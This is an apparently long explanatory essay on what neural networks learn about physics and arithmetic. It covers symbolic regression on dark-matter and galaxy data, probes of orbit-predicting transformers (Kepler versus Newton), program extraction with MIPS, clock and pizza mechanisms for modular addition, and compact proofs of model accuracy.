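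Even Newton's law is not exactly true. Mercury's orbit turns 43 seconds of arc per century faster than the law predicts, and explaining the difference required Einstein's much more complicated theory. A person who knows only Newton's law still understands a great deal about the planets. Wilkenfeld's view explains this well, but it gives no way to tell from the compression alone where the law will fail.

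### A formula for dark matter

In the 2020 study, Cranmer and colleagues also tried their method on a problem with no known answer. They used a simulation of the universe containing 215,854 halos, which are clumps of dark matter. The task was to predict how dense the matter around each halo is from the properties of nearby halos. An existing formula designed by scientists had an average error of 0.121. The researchers extracted a new one from a graph network, and its error was 0.088:

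δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ)

eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆ rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

Here δᵢ is the excess density at halo i, M is a halo's mass, rᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos, and the Cs are fitted constants.

The researchers then repeated the experiment without the 20% of halos in the densest surroundings and found a formula of the same form. They tested both the network and the formula on the excluded halos.

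| Model | Error on training halos | Error on the missing halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network had a lower error than the formula on familiar halos. On unfamiliar ones, the network's error more than doubled, while the formula's rose by 10%. This is good evidence that a short formula can extrapolate better than the network it came from, though the evidence comes from one simulation and one way of withholding data.

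It is much weaker evidence that the formula is a law of nature. The fitted value of C₇ is about 20, so the formula counts neighbours almost fully up to a certain distance and almost ignores them beyond it. The scientists' formula already had such a sharp cutoff. The new formula looks more like a good summary of how halos cluster than a force law, and the researchers said that some of its features still needed explaining.

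### Putting formulas back into networks

SymTorch is a software package that applies this method to many kinds of network. It records the inputs and outputs of any part the user chooses, uses PySR to find formulas that fit them, and can replace that part with a formula. The rest of the network can then continue training to compensate for any errors.

Tan and colleagues tested it on the Lorenz system, a set of three equations whose solutions are chaotic. They trained a network on a single path, then replaced its central part with formulas. The original network was more accurate on the training path, but the version with formulas had much lower average error on 200 new paths. The formulas differed from the Lorenz equations, partly because they used coordinates the network had learned in training and partly because the network had learned the system imperfectly.

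They also replaced some layers of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A layer handles far too many numbers for symbolic regression, so they compressed its inputs to 32 numbers and its outputs to eight, then found a formula for each of the eight. With one layer replaced, the model ran 2.4% faster but predicted text slightly less well. Most of the loss came from the compression, because the model did about as badly when they compressed the numbers but kept the original layer. This may be a useful way to save computing time, but a reader can't learn much about what the layer does from eight formulas in 32 unnamed variables.

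In another experiment, Tan and colleagues asked the language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to add pairs of three-digit numbers and looked for a formula that matched its answers. PySR's list of candidates included x₀ + x₁, but the formula with the best score also contained a sine and the term 1/(x₀ − 70.16). They conclude that the model mostly adds correctly but makes some systematic errors. Since the goal here is to describe the model, the plain sum would mislead by hiding those errors. The longer formula may still be a poor guide to how the model adds, because it comes only from the model's outputs and the fraction grows without limit as x₀ approaches 70.16, just below the three-digit range.

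### Galaxies and a law with no unique form

Lemos and colleagues write that their formula, unlike the network, can model the dynamics of galaxies. But in the outer parts of galaxies, stars and gas accelerate more than Newton's law predicts from the visible matter. Most astronomers explain this with dark matter, and some propose a different law of gravity. In *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026) used symbolic regression to study the relation between the visible matter and the observed acceleration.

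Their program, NestyNet-SR, fits a neural network to the data and uses its derivatives to break the problem into simpler parts. It recovered all 120 equations in a physics benchmark from noise-free data, but only about half when the researchers added noise a tenth as large as the variation in the data. Measurements of galaxies are noisy, unlike the smooth orbits from HORIZONS.

The researchers selected 48 galaxies, used 34 to find a relation, and kept 14 for testing. They supplied the accelerations due to gas and to stars separately and looked for a way to combine them. The best combination was the gas value plus about 0.56 (±0.14) times the star value, which agrees with the 0.5 that astronomers expect from studies of starlight. A curve based on this single quantity predicted accelerations in the test galaxies to within a factor of about 1.35, while an unrestricted network using both inputs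 was typically wrong by a factor of about 4.5.

The formula for the curve was much less certain. Five candidates, including a simple power law and an expression with a square root, predicted the test galaxies about equally well. The differences between them were smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements, and longer formulas did no better. Ibata and colleagues therefore reported a family of possible laws.

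These formulas can disagree greatly outside the range of the galaxy data. In the middle of that range, where accelerations are about 10⁻¹⁰ m/s², the observed acceleration rises roughly as the 0.7 power of the acceleration due to visible matter. A power law with this exponent would make the Sun's pull on the Earth about a hundred times too weak. The square-root expression approaches Newton's law at high accelerations, so it gives almost exactly the right value. Choosing between them therefore requires knowledge from outside the galaxy data, such as how the Earth moves.

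Ibata and colleagues could still measure how steeply the curve rises without choosing a formula. The power increases from about 0.48 at the lowest accelerations they could assess to 0.86 at the highest, approaching the value of 1 that Newton's law gives for visible matter alone. They gave no value where the data were too weak to support one.

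## A transformer that predicts orbits without Newton's law

Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law from a network with a built-in place for force and mass. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer would learn the law without that help. The transformer predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly, but when it was trained a little further to predict forces, its predictions did not follow Newton's law. In 2026 several groups repeated or altered the experiment, and they disagree about what such a network learns.

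### Orbits as sequences

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The simulation included the star's pull on each planet but not the much weaker pull between planets. Each system became a sequence of 1,000 positions, recorded either a week or six months apart. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 narrow bins, so that positions became symbols from a fixed list, like words in a text. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each position from the ones before it.

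The network's R² was above 0.9999 on systems it was not trained on. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. One step ahead, the network's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that predicts the planet will not move. A hundred steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

This score doesn't show how the network makes its predictions. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which is enough to predict positions very well. Newton later derived the ellipses from a force between bodies that also explains much else, such as the tides. Both accounts give the right positions, so testing a network's predicted positions can't show which one it resembles.

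### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at how the network learns something new. A learner with only a few examples has to fill in the gaps, and its inductive bias is its tendency to fill them in one way and not another. In Newtonian mechanics, everything about a planet's future depends on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. If the network had organized orbits by their state, it should fill in the gaps by state too. The test, which they call an inductive bias probe, has five steps:

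1. Invent a task whose answers depend only on the state. For orbits, each answer was a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the state.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 examples of the task. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a network that has already learned something else.
3. Record the copy's answers for other orbits.
4. Repeat this with 100 different tasks, starting from the original network each time.
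5. Check whether orbits in similar states get similar answers, using as a standard a simple model that receives the true state as its input.

The network did badly. Its copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

A smaller experiment from the same paper illustrates the idea more simply. A walker moves along a line of five squares. Starting from the first square, "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on the second. A learner that tracks the walker's square should treat these sequences alike in any new task that depends only on that square. A transformer trained on such sequences always predicted a legal next move, but it scored only 0.48 for treating sequences that end on the same square alike, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

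The board game Othello gave a similar result. Five kinds of network predicted legal moves more than 99% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the whole board, it often got pieces wrong, but its board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. It apparently kept only as much of the board as it needed to find legal moves. The networks that did better on the probe also tended to do better after further training to predict which colour had more pieces. The five networks' accuracy on this task ranged from 79% to 97%, and their nearly perfect legal-move scores did little to predict the differences. But a network can do poorly on the probe and still have learned something useful. The trained transformer was worse than an untrained one at telling different boards apart, yet it reached 96% on the counting task, against 75% for the untrained one.

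### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues also tested force directly. They fine-tuned the orbit network on the planets of our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression to look for a short formula that matched its predictions. They ran the search on five samples of 1,000 predictions, which they call galaxies, and got five different formulas. One was:

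F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

Another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), where m₁ is the planet's mass and r is its distance from the star. For comparison, they gave the true states to a simple model and ran the same search on its predictions. This time the search returned Newton's law for all five samples.

They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it "constructs different laws for each sample". The evidence for this is weak, because all five samples came from one fine-tuned network with fixed weights. The network computed the same function throughout, and only the search's choice of formula varied. When predictions follow no short formula, chance features of the sample can determine which formula the search picks. The first formula suggests that this happened here. If m₁ is in solar masses, the unit in the simulations, it never exceeds 0.001, so cos(2.19m₁) is always almost exactly 1 and the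 whole formula is practically a constant. The search had therefore found almost no pattern in that sample. The five formulas are good evidence that the network's force predictions did not obey Newton's law, but poor evidence that the network used a different law for each sample.

The comparison model was also very different from a transformer. To predict a force, it found the two most similar states among the training examples and combined their forces. The researchers had chosen test points close to those examples. Its success shows that the examples contained enough information for a learner that starts with the true state. A more informative comparison would be a transformer already known to compute forces, fine-tuned in the same way.

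### Whether fine-tuning damaged the network

The formulas describe what a fine-tuned network predicted about forces, not the steps by which the original network predicted orbits. The original may have had no compact method, or it may have had one that the fine-tuning failed to use.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that a model can learn a law and still fail to apply it to a new task. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 the positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces. The models mostly predicted the remaining values badly, and symbolic regression on their answers did not return Newton's law, although any of these models could have stated the law if asked.

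Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning can destroy what it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment with a network of the same size, but kept its weights fixed and fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's activations, to predict force. On 50 sets of unfamiliar systems, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.45 for a similar probe on the raw coordinates. When they fine-tuned the whole network instead, the correlation was 0.05. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's forces ran strongly opposite to the true ones, as if the Sun were pushing the planet away.

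They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. Fine-tuning weakened the network's record of speed and distance but left its record of mass intact. This explanation fits the test on our solar system, which has only one star. It fits the five formulas less well, because Vafa and colleagues got those after fine-tuning on systems whose stars had many masses.

Internò and colleagues' further claim that they recovered Newton's inverse-square law from the frozen network overstates their results. A correlation of 0.91 accounts for only about 83% of the variation, and for Venus the correlation fell to about 0.4. Their best formula was 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine term. A simpler candidate was 1/(1/r + 1.16), in which the force grows with distance. Because they had fitted the probe to true forces, some trace of 1/r² in its output is unsurprising. The result does show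 that the original network contained much more information about force than the fine-tuned one could use.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In the same study, a network failed to learn a simulation of an exploding star, and a linear probe correctly found almost no information about the star's energy. Fine-tuning raised the correlation with the true energy from 0.21 to 0.71 because the network learned to predict the energy during the test.

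### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, suspected that the bins were part of the problem. Each bin starts with its own random list of numbers, so a network has to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, a linear probe could recover a bin's position from its list with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a network that represents positions this poorly can't calculate distances, and so can't calculate forces. But the network's predictions were far too accurate for it to lack information about position. It may have stored that information in a form that a linear probe can't recover, which Liu and colleagues accept is possible in principle.

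They trained their own transformers on a simpler problem, with one planet and a fixed star of constant mass. These networks received coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the star or flew away. The researchers then added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the networks learned to correct for errors. With the right amount of noise, they predicted better than networks that used bins.

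They then varied the context, which is the number of past positions the network can use. In Newtonian mechanics, two are enough if the time step Δt is short:

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) + Δt² **a**(t), with **a** = −GM**r**/r³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends the path towards the star. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1, in units where GM is 1 and Δt is 0.2. It is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one time step earlier. A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it back by 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true position to three decimal places.

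A Keplerian method reaches the same point by fitting an ellipse to many past positions, in this case a circle of radius 1, and moving the planet another 0.2 radians along the curve. It calculates the shape of the whole orbit along the way, whereas the Newtonian method calculates an acceleration instead.

Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes for both kinds of quantity to see which method their networks resembled. The table gives the approximate R² of the best probes.

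| Context | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| 2 positions | 0.9 | 0.999 |

As the context grew from 2 to 100 positions, the networks became steadily more Keplerian and less Newtonian. The long-context network also predicted orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, whose effect can be seen in the formula above. If the current position is wrong by 0.01 and the previous one is wrong by 0.01 in the opposite direction, the straight-line part of the next prediction is wrong by 0.03. When the network fits 100 positions, such errors mostly cancel.

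### What a probe can establish

These results make it plausible that a transformer can predict orbits by a compact method that doesn't involve force. Someone who tested only for force would see a mediocre result and might conclude that the network had no method. Liu and colleagues found the ellipses because they thought to look for them, and they acknowledge that probing requires knowing what to look for. Vafa and colleagues point out the same limitation in the inductive bias probe, which requires an analyst to specify a candidate before testing for it. Either set of results could come from a third method that nobody has thought of.

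The probes also don't show that the networks use the information the probes find. Each network held a fair amount of information about the other's quantities, which was unavoidable because, with the star's mass fixed, the planet's position determines the force, and two nearby positions are enough to work out the whole ellipse. So the table mainly shows how easily a weighted sum can read each quantity. That is only a clue to the method, though a reasonable one, since a network that calculates a force will probably have a readable value for it somewhere. The philosophical paper *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a probe trained afterwards may show that a system carries some information without showing that the system can derive anything from it.

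In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) took a perfect simulator of a pole balanced on a cart and added noise to the step that calculates the next state. Probes could still read the current state perfectly, with an R² of 1, but a controller that planned with the simulator did worse as the noise increased. The probes could not detect the fault because they read only the current state, and the fault was in the calculation of the next one.

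A researcher could get stronger evidence by overwriting the value that seems to represent force and checking whether the predicted orbit bends by the amount Newton's law requires. They could then do the same with the shape of the ellipse in the other network. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a study in which researchers trained transformers on simple oscillators and required causal as well as correlational evidence before concluding that the networks used a standard method from physics.

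Some apparent discoveries of laws need even more caution. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports that patterns inside a network trained on simulated orbits obey Kepler's third law, which makes an orbit's frequency proportional to the −3/2 power of its size (the fitted power was −1.4991). But anything inside a network that repeats once per orbit has the same frequency as the orbit, so it will obey the law no matter how the network works.

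### When the score prefers Kepler

A developer choosing between the two networks by score would pick the Keplerian one. Whether that is the right choice depends on what the network is for. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the study, Liu writes that "world models are not unique" and that several may do equally well when the task is narrow. People, for example, can predict where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations. Liu suggests training on more varied tasks, including chaotic motion, which a network can't predict by continuing an ellipse.

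The plain-language summary of *From Kepler to Newton* makes the stronger claim that the strategy networks often learn without the extra assumptions does not reflect the true physical mechanism. That is correct about the planets. But if the network does predict orbits by continuing ellipses, a person who described the network with Newton's law would make wrong predictions about its behavior.

Suppose a collision knocks a planet onto a new orbit. A network that works from forces has all the information it needs two positions later. A network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would still be using many from the old orbit, so its predictions should be poor until those positions drop out of its context. This would be easy to test. Liu and colleagues expect Newtonian models to cope better with unfamiliar situations in general, but call this speculation. Even their Newtonian network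 would probably fail if the star's mass changed, because the mass was the same in every orbit it learned from.

Later work supports the worry about ranking models by score. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider studied a system trained on 30 simulated control tasks and found no correlation between how well it did a task and how accurately its internal model predicted what would happen next. Other parts of such a system can make up for a poor internal model. When the researchers removed those parts from versions trained on images, leaving only the internal model to plan with, performance on two tasks fell sharply.

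Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, returned to transformers that predict orbits from bins. Without adding any information about force to the training, they gave each planet's position relative to its star and trained the network to predict how its activations would change from one moment to the next. They then fine-tuned the network on a few true forces and measured how well its predicted forces agreed in direction with the true ones. The training changes raised the average agreement from 0.34 to 0.54, where 1 means the forces always point the same way. So a transformer's poor performance on the force test depends partly on how it was trained.

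This network's average squared error on ordinary orbits was more than twice that of a rival design that compares the bodies in pairs, but it did better than the rival on more elongated orbits and on much longer forecasts. The force results come from a single training run, so the link between learning forces easily and predicting unusual orbits well is still tentative.

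## Networks that do arithmetic: extracted programs and proofs of performance

The orbit transformers were hard to interpret partly because nobody knew which method to look for. Networks that do arithmetic are easier, because they can be tiny and researchers know the right answer to every problem. Researchers have turned their understanding of such networks into guarantees, either by replacing the network with a program and proving the program correct, or by proving something about the network itself.

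### From a network to a program

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a system called MIPS that converts small networks into Python programs. It uses recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a few numbers, called the hidden state, from each item to the next:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ), yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the current item, hᵢ is the hidden state, yᵢ is the output, and f and g are small networks. MIPS works in four steps:

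1. Search for the smallest network that can do the task. MIPS trains five networks of each size it tries and looks for one that gets all 65,536 examples in a test batch right.
2. Rewrite the network's weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs.
3. Record the hidden states for many inputs and look for a pattern. Tight clusters suggest that the network is storing bits, and a regular grid suggests that it is storing whole numbers.
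4. List how each state leads to the next, and use symbolic regression to find short formulas that reproduce the list.

One task was to add two ten-digit binary numbers, starting from the ones place. The network's hidden state had two numbers, and 10,000 recorded states formed four clusters. Two bits have four possible combinations, so MIPS tried all 24 ways of matching combinations to clusters and kept the one that gave the shortest program. One bit turned out to be the output digit and the other was the carry. If s and t are the two digits being added, the program's rules are:

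output = carry XOR s XOR t

new carry = 1 if carry + s + t > 1, and 0 otherwise

XOR gives 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1. The table shows the program adding 6 (0110) and 3 (0011).

| Place | Digit of 6 | Digit of 3 | Carry in | Output | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Twos | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Eights | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

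Reading the outputs from the bottom up gives 1001, which is 9. Neither the network nor MIPS was programmed with a rule for carrying, but this is the same method children learn at school with decimal digits. Engineers call it a ripple-carry adder.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The language model GPT-4 Turbo solved 30, including 11 that MIPS could not, but language models have since improved so much that this comparison is only of historical interest. The researchers had dropped every task that their recurrent networks failed to learn perfectly, so the score measures how often MIPS could extract a program from a network that already worked.

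Some failures were near misses. In one task, a few wrong entries in the list of state changes stopped MIPS from finding a formula. Other failures were more fundamental. MIPS assumes that a network has a finite set of states, but the networks used continuously varying quantities to find the most common number in a list.

### Why part of the simplification is exact

Suppose one network doubles its input, stores the result, and later multiplies it by 3. Another stores the input unchanged and later multiplies it by 6. Their weights differ, but their outputs are the same for every input. When a hidden state holds several numbers, many more sets of weights give the same outputs, because a network can mix the numbers in any reversible way as long as later weights undo the mixing. Training starts from random weights, so it usually ends with an arbitrary, messy mixture.

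MIPS looks for a mixture that makes the weights simple. Before the clean-up, one program for adding the last five numbers in a list had constants such as 480 and −187 in its rules. Afterwards, it stored the five numbers and added them. This is consistent with the theorem behind Rudin's dilemma, because a network's weights are usually a much longer description than its task needs.

Other parts of the process are approximate. MIPS rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number, and it treats all states in a cluster as identical. Either step could change an output, so the finished program needs its own test. Michaud and colleagues counted a task as solved only if the program gave the right answer every time.

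### What a proof about the program covers

The researchers translated the adder by hand into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved that it adds ten-digit binary numbers correctly. They write that the result holds for any binary numbers, which the theorem doesn't show. There are 1,048,576 pairs of ten-digit binary numbers, so a computer could have quickly tested both the program and the network on every pair.

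A short argument proves that the program correctly adds numbers of any length. At each place, the carry and the two digits add up to 0, 1, 2 or 3. The program's rules ensure that this total equals the output digit plus twice the new carry, which counts double because it moves to the next place. So if the outputs and the carry correctly represent the sum before a step, they still do after it. They are correct at the start, when everything is zero, so they are correct at every step. Testing could not establish this, because there are infinitely many lengths.

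The proof that the extracted program adds correctly doesn't guarantee that the network does, because the network stores the carry as a point near the centre of a cluster and not as an exact bit. Suppose that with each digit the point drifts towards a neighbouring cluster by 1% of the distance between them. The network would add ten-digit numbers correctly but could start making mistakes after about 50 digits. Anyone who wants the benefit of the proof should therefore run the program instead of the network.

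Proofs about programs have become much easier to produce. In *DafnyBench*, Loughridge et al. asked language models such as GPT-4 to supply the hints that Dafny needs to verify a program, and the best method succeeded on 68% of more than 750 programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a far larger project, in which the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs ran to 180 million lines, according to the headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026).

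Nobody has to read all those lines or trust the model that wrote them. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small, separately verified program checks each proof and rejects any that is invalid. People still need to read the theorem statement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of computer. They rule out crashes and memory errors, but a library can avoid both and still return wrong answers. A neural network is also code, and a proof that it never crashes would be almost no evidence that its answers are right, because that depends on its weights.

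### Adding on a clock

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out much of how a small transformer does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. For example, 9 + 5 = 2 when the modulus is 12, just as five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Their network used a modulus of 113.

The network represents each number as a point on a circle. With 12 numbers, each step is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.866, 0.5) for 5. It then uses the rules for adding angles:

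cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866

The point (0.5, 0.866) is at 60°, which is the position of 2. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate c by the cosine of the angle between c and this point. The right answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours, 1 and 3, each score 0.87, which leaves little margin for error.

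The network solves this by using several circles, each with a different step size, or frequency. On a second circle with steps of 150°, neighbouring numbers are far apart. Adding the scores from the two circles gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other candidate.

Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the network's weights and activations. They also found that removing the few frequencies named in their explanation ruined the network's answers, while removing the others did no harm. This is stronger evidence than the probes gave for the orbit networks, because it shows that the network depends on the waves. But Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the explanation described what went into the network's middle layer and what came out, without explaining how the layer turned one into the other.

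### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some networks do modular addition by a different method from Nanda's. They called Nanda's method the clock and the new one the pizza, because the pizza method uses points inside the circle as well as on its edge.

A pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between 9 and 5 is (−0.433, −0.25), which lies in the direction of 7, their ordinary average. Doubling that angle from 210° to 420° gives a full turn plus 60°, which is the direction of 2. The clock method requires multiplying inputs, which is awkward for a network built from weighted sums and simple non-linear steps. Such a network can average easily, and doubling the angle needs only something like an absolute value. In these experiments, the pizza method appeared in networks whose attention was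 fixed to give the two inputs equal weight.

The two methods give different scores to a candidate c. In these formulas, k is the frequency:

clock: cos(k(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. For 9 and 5, this distance is 0.5. For 9 and 3, which are on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is the centre, so every candidate scores zero and this circle provides no information. A pizza network's confidence should therefore be lower when the two numbers are nearly opposite, even if all its answers are correct.

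Yip and colleagues compared the clock and pizza formulas with the scores from a network that averages its inputs. The clock formula fitted better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86 for the pizza formula. But when they isolated the part of the middle layer that acts like an absolute value, the pizza formula fitted better, with 0.99 against 0.85. They traced the difference to weaker waves at twice each main frequency, which help most when the two numbers are nearly opposite. The network evidently uses the pizza method and then corrects it where it works poorly. This correction makes its outputs resemble the clock method's, so comparing the formulas with the outputs alone would have led to the wrong choice.

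How different the clock and pizza methods are depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. In one pizza network with a modulus of 59, for example, a neuron that responded strongly to a number also responded strongly to the numbers four above and four below it. On this view, clocks and pizzas combine the same kind of partial information but compute it differently. The difference still matters for predicting which sums will be hard for a network.

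### Proofs about the network itself

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) kept the network and tried to prove it accurate. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all possible sequences.

The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copy whatever they attend to. For the sequence 10, 12, 7, 11, about 73% of the attention goes to 12, 21% to 11, 6% to 10 and almost none to 7. The order of the numbers hardly matters, since average accuracy stayed practically the same when the researchers removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on position.

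The most direct proof of accuracy is to run the network on all 64⁴ sequences, nearly 17 million of them, and count the right answers. This gives the exact figure and requires no understanding of how the network works, but the computation grows very quickly with sequence length. Sequences of ten numbers would require 69 billion times as many checks.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention averages over the numbers in the sequence, so a mixture of wrong candidates is never worse for the network than the worst of them alone. To certify the sequence 10, 12, 7, 11, the proof only needs to check sequences that contain 12, the final 11, and copies of either 10 or 7, but not both. It therefore considers combinations of three numbers instead of four, and still only three for longer sequences.

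Even shorter proofs treat parts of the network separately and use the worst case for each, which can give a weaker bound than necessary. Suppose the network adds two quantities, y and −y, where y is either 0 or 10. The sum is always 0. But taking the worst case for each quantity separately means using y = 0 for the first and y = 10 for the second, which proves only that the sum is at least −10. The researchers strengthened the bound by moving the average effect of a shared value from one part to the other before taking the worst cases.

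The table gives the approximate cost of checking each kind of proof and the accuracy it guarantees, averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Treat parts separately, with the correction | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Treat parts separately, without it | 2 million | 34.9% |

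The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The guarantee weakens quickly in later proofs. The researchers tried 102 strategies in all, and the shorter proofs generally relied on more knowledge of the mechanism and gave looser guarantees.

A mistaken explanation does much less damage here than it did with LIME or ProPublica's regression. The proof assumes the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out, so a poor explanation lowers the guaranteed accuracy but doesn't make the guarantee false. This also provides a way to grade explanations, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends. For instance, some of the shortest proofs assumed that attention to a number depends only on that number's size. Among proofs of about the same length, the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks where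 this assumption was closer to true.

### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle was the small remainder that no explanation covered. Suppose a simplified description of a network leaves out 100 effects, each of which changes the result by at most 0.01. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and the total error is 1. If their signs are random, the total is typically around 0.1. A proof has to allow for the worst case unless someone can show why it won't happen. Later parts of the network can also amplify the errors.

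Gross and colleagues encountered this problem even in a one-layer transformer. Its attention calculation multiplies several matrices, and a very simple pattern approximates the product well. But when they approximated each matrix separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless. They could recover a useful guarantee by multiplying the matrices in full, but the approximation was meant to avoid that work.

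They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, this is a serious problem for proofs about large models, where an error can pass through dozens of layers. A researcher might understand everything important about such a model and still be unable to prove anything useful about it.

### Rectangles under a curve

The networks in this experiment lacked the kind of middle layer found in most transformers. Yip and colleagues tried the same approach on such a layer, in pizza networks that add numbers modulo 59. The layer has 512 neurons and doubles the angle. Earlier researchers had confirmed this only by running the layer on every input.

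Yip and colleagues noticed that each neuron responds mainly to one frequency and has a characteristic angle φ, and that the angle in its output weights is almost exactly 2φ. This reminded them of a formula from calculus:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full circle, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is the score the network needs. An integral is the area under a curve, and a standard way to estimate it is to add up the areas of many narrow rectangles. In this explanation, each neuron supplies one rectangle.

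The explanation also gives a limit on the layer's error. The relevant curve never has a slope steeper than 2, so it stays close to the top of a narrow rectangle. A computer can therefore calculate the largest possible error from the neurons' angles and weights, without running the layer on any input. The table shows the results for the four frequencies the main network uses, as a fraction of the integral's typical size.

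| Frequency | Actual error | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

Any limit below 1 is some evidence for the explanation, but these limits are 10 to 16 times the true errors. The method assumes the worst error at every rectangle, but an underestimate at one rectangle partly cancels an overestimate at the one before. The researchers saw this cancellation but did not know how to prove it with little computation.

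They trained 150 more networks to see how general the explanation was. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output, as the explanation requires. Most of the others came close. So the explanation applies to most of these networks, but a proof for one may not hold for another.

Testing every input was enough to establish that the networks can add, because there are only 3,481 pairs of numbers below 59, and the networks got every pair right. The proof is useful as a demanding test of the explanation, and as practice for networks with too many inputs to check individually.

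### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggested that researchers might give up worst-case guarantees and seek results that hold in typical cases. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has been pursuing this idea. It wants to estimate how a network behaves on average by analysing its weights. According to ARC's post *Competing with sampling*, the method succeeds if its estimate is better than one obtained by running the network on random inputs.

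The talk *Low probability estimation* describes ARC's "matching sampling principle" roughly as the conjecture that a method that uses a network's structure can always estimate a quantity at least as well as random sampling can. This is a bold claim, because it would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play, given enough information about how the programs were trained.

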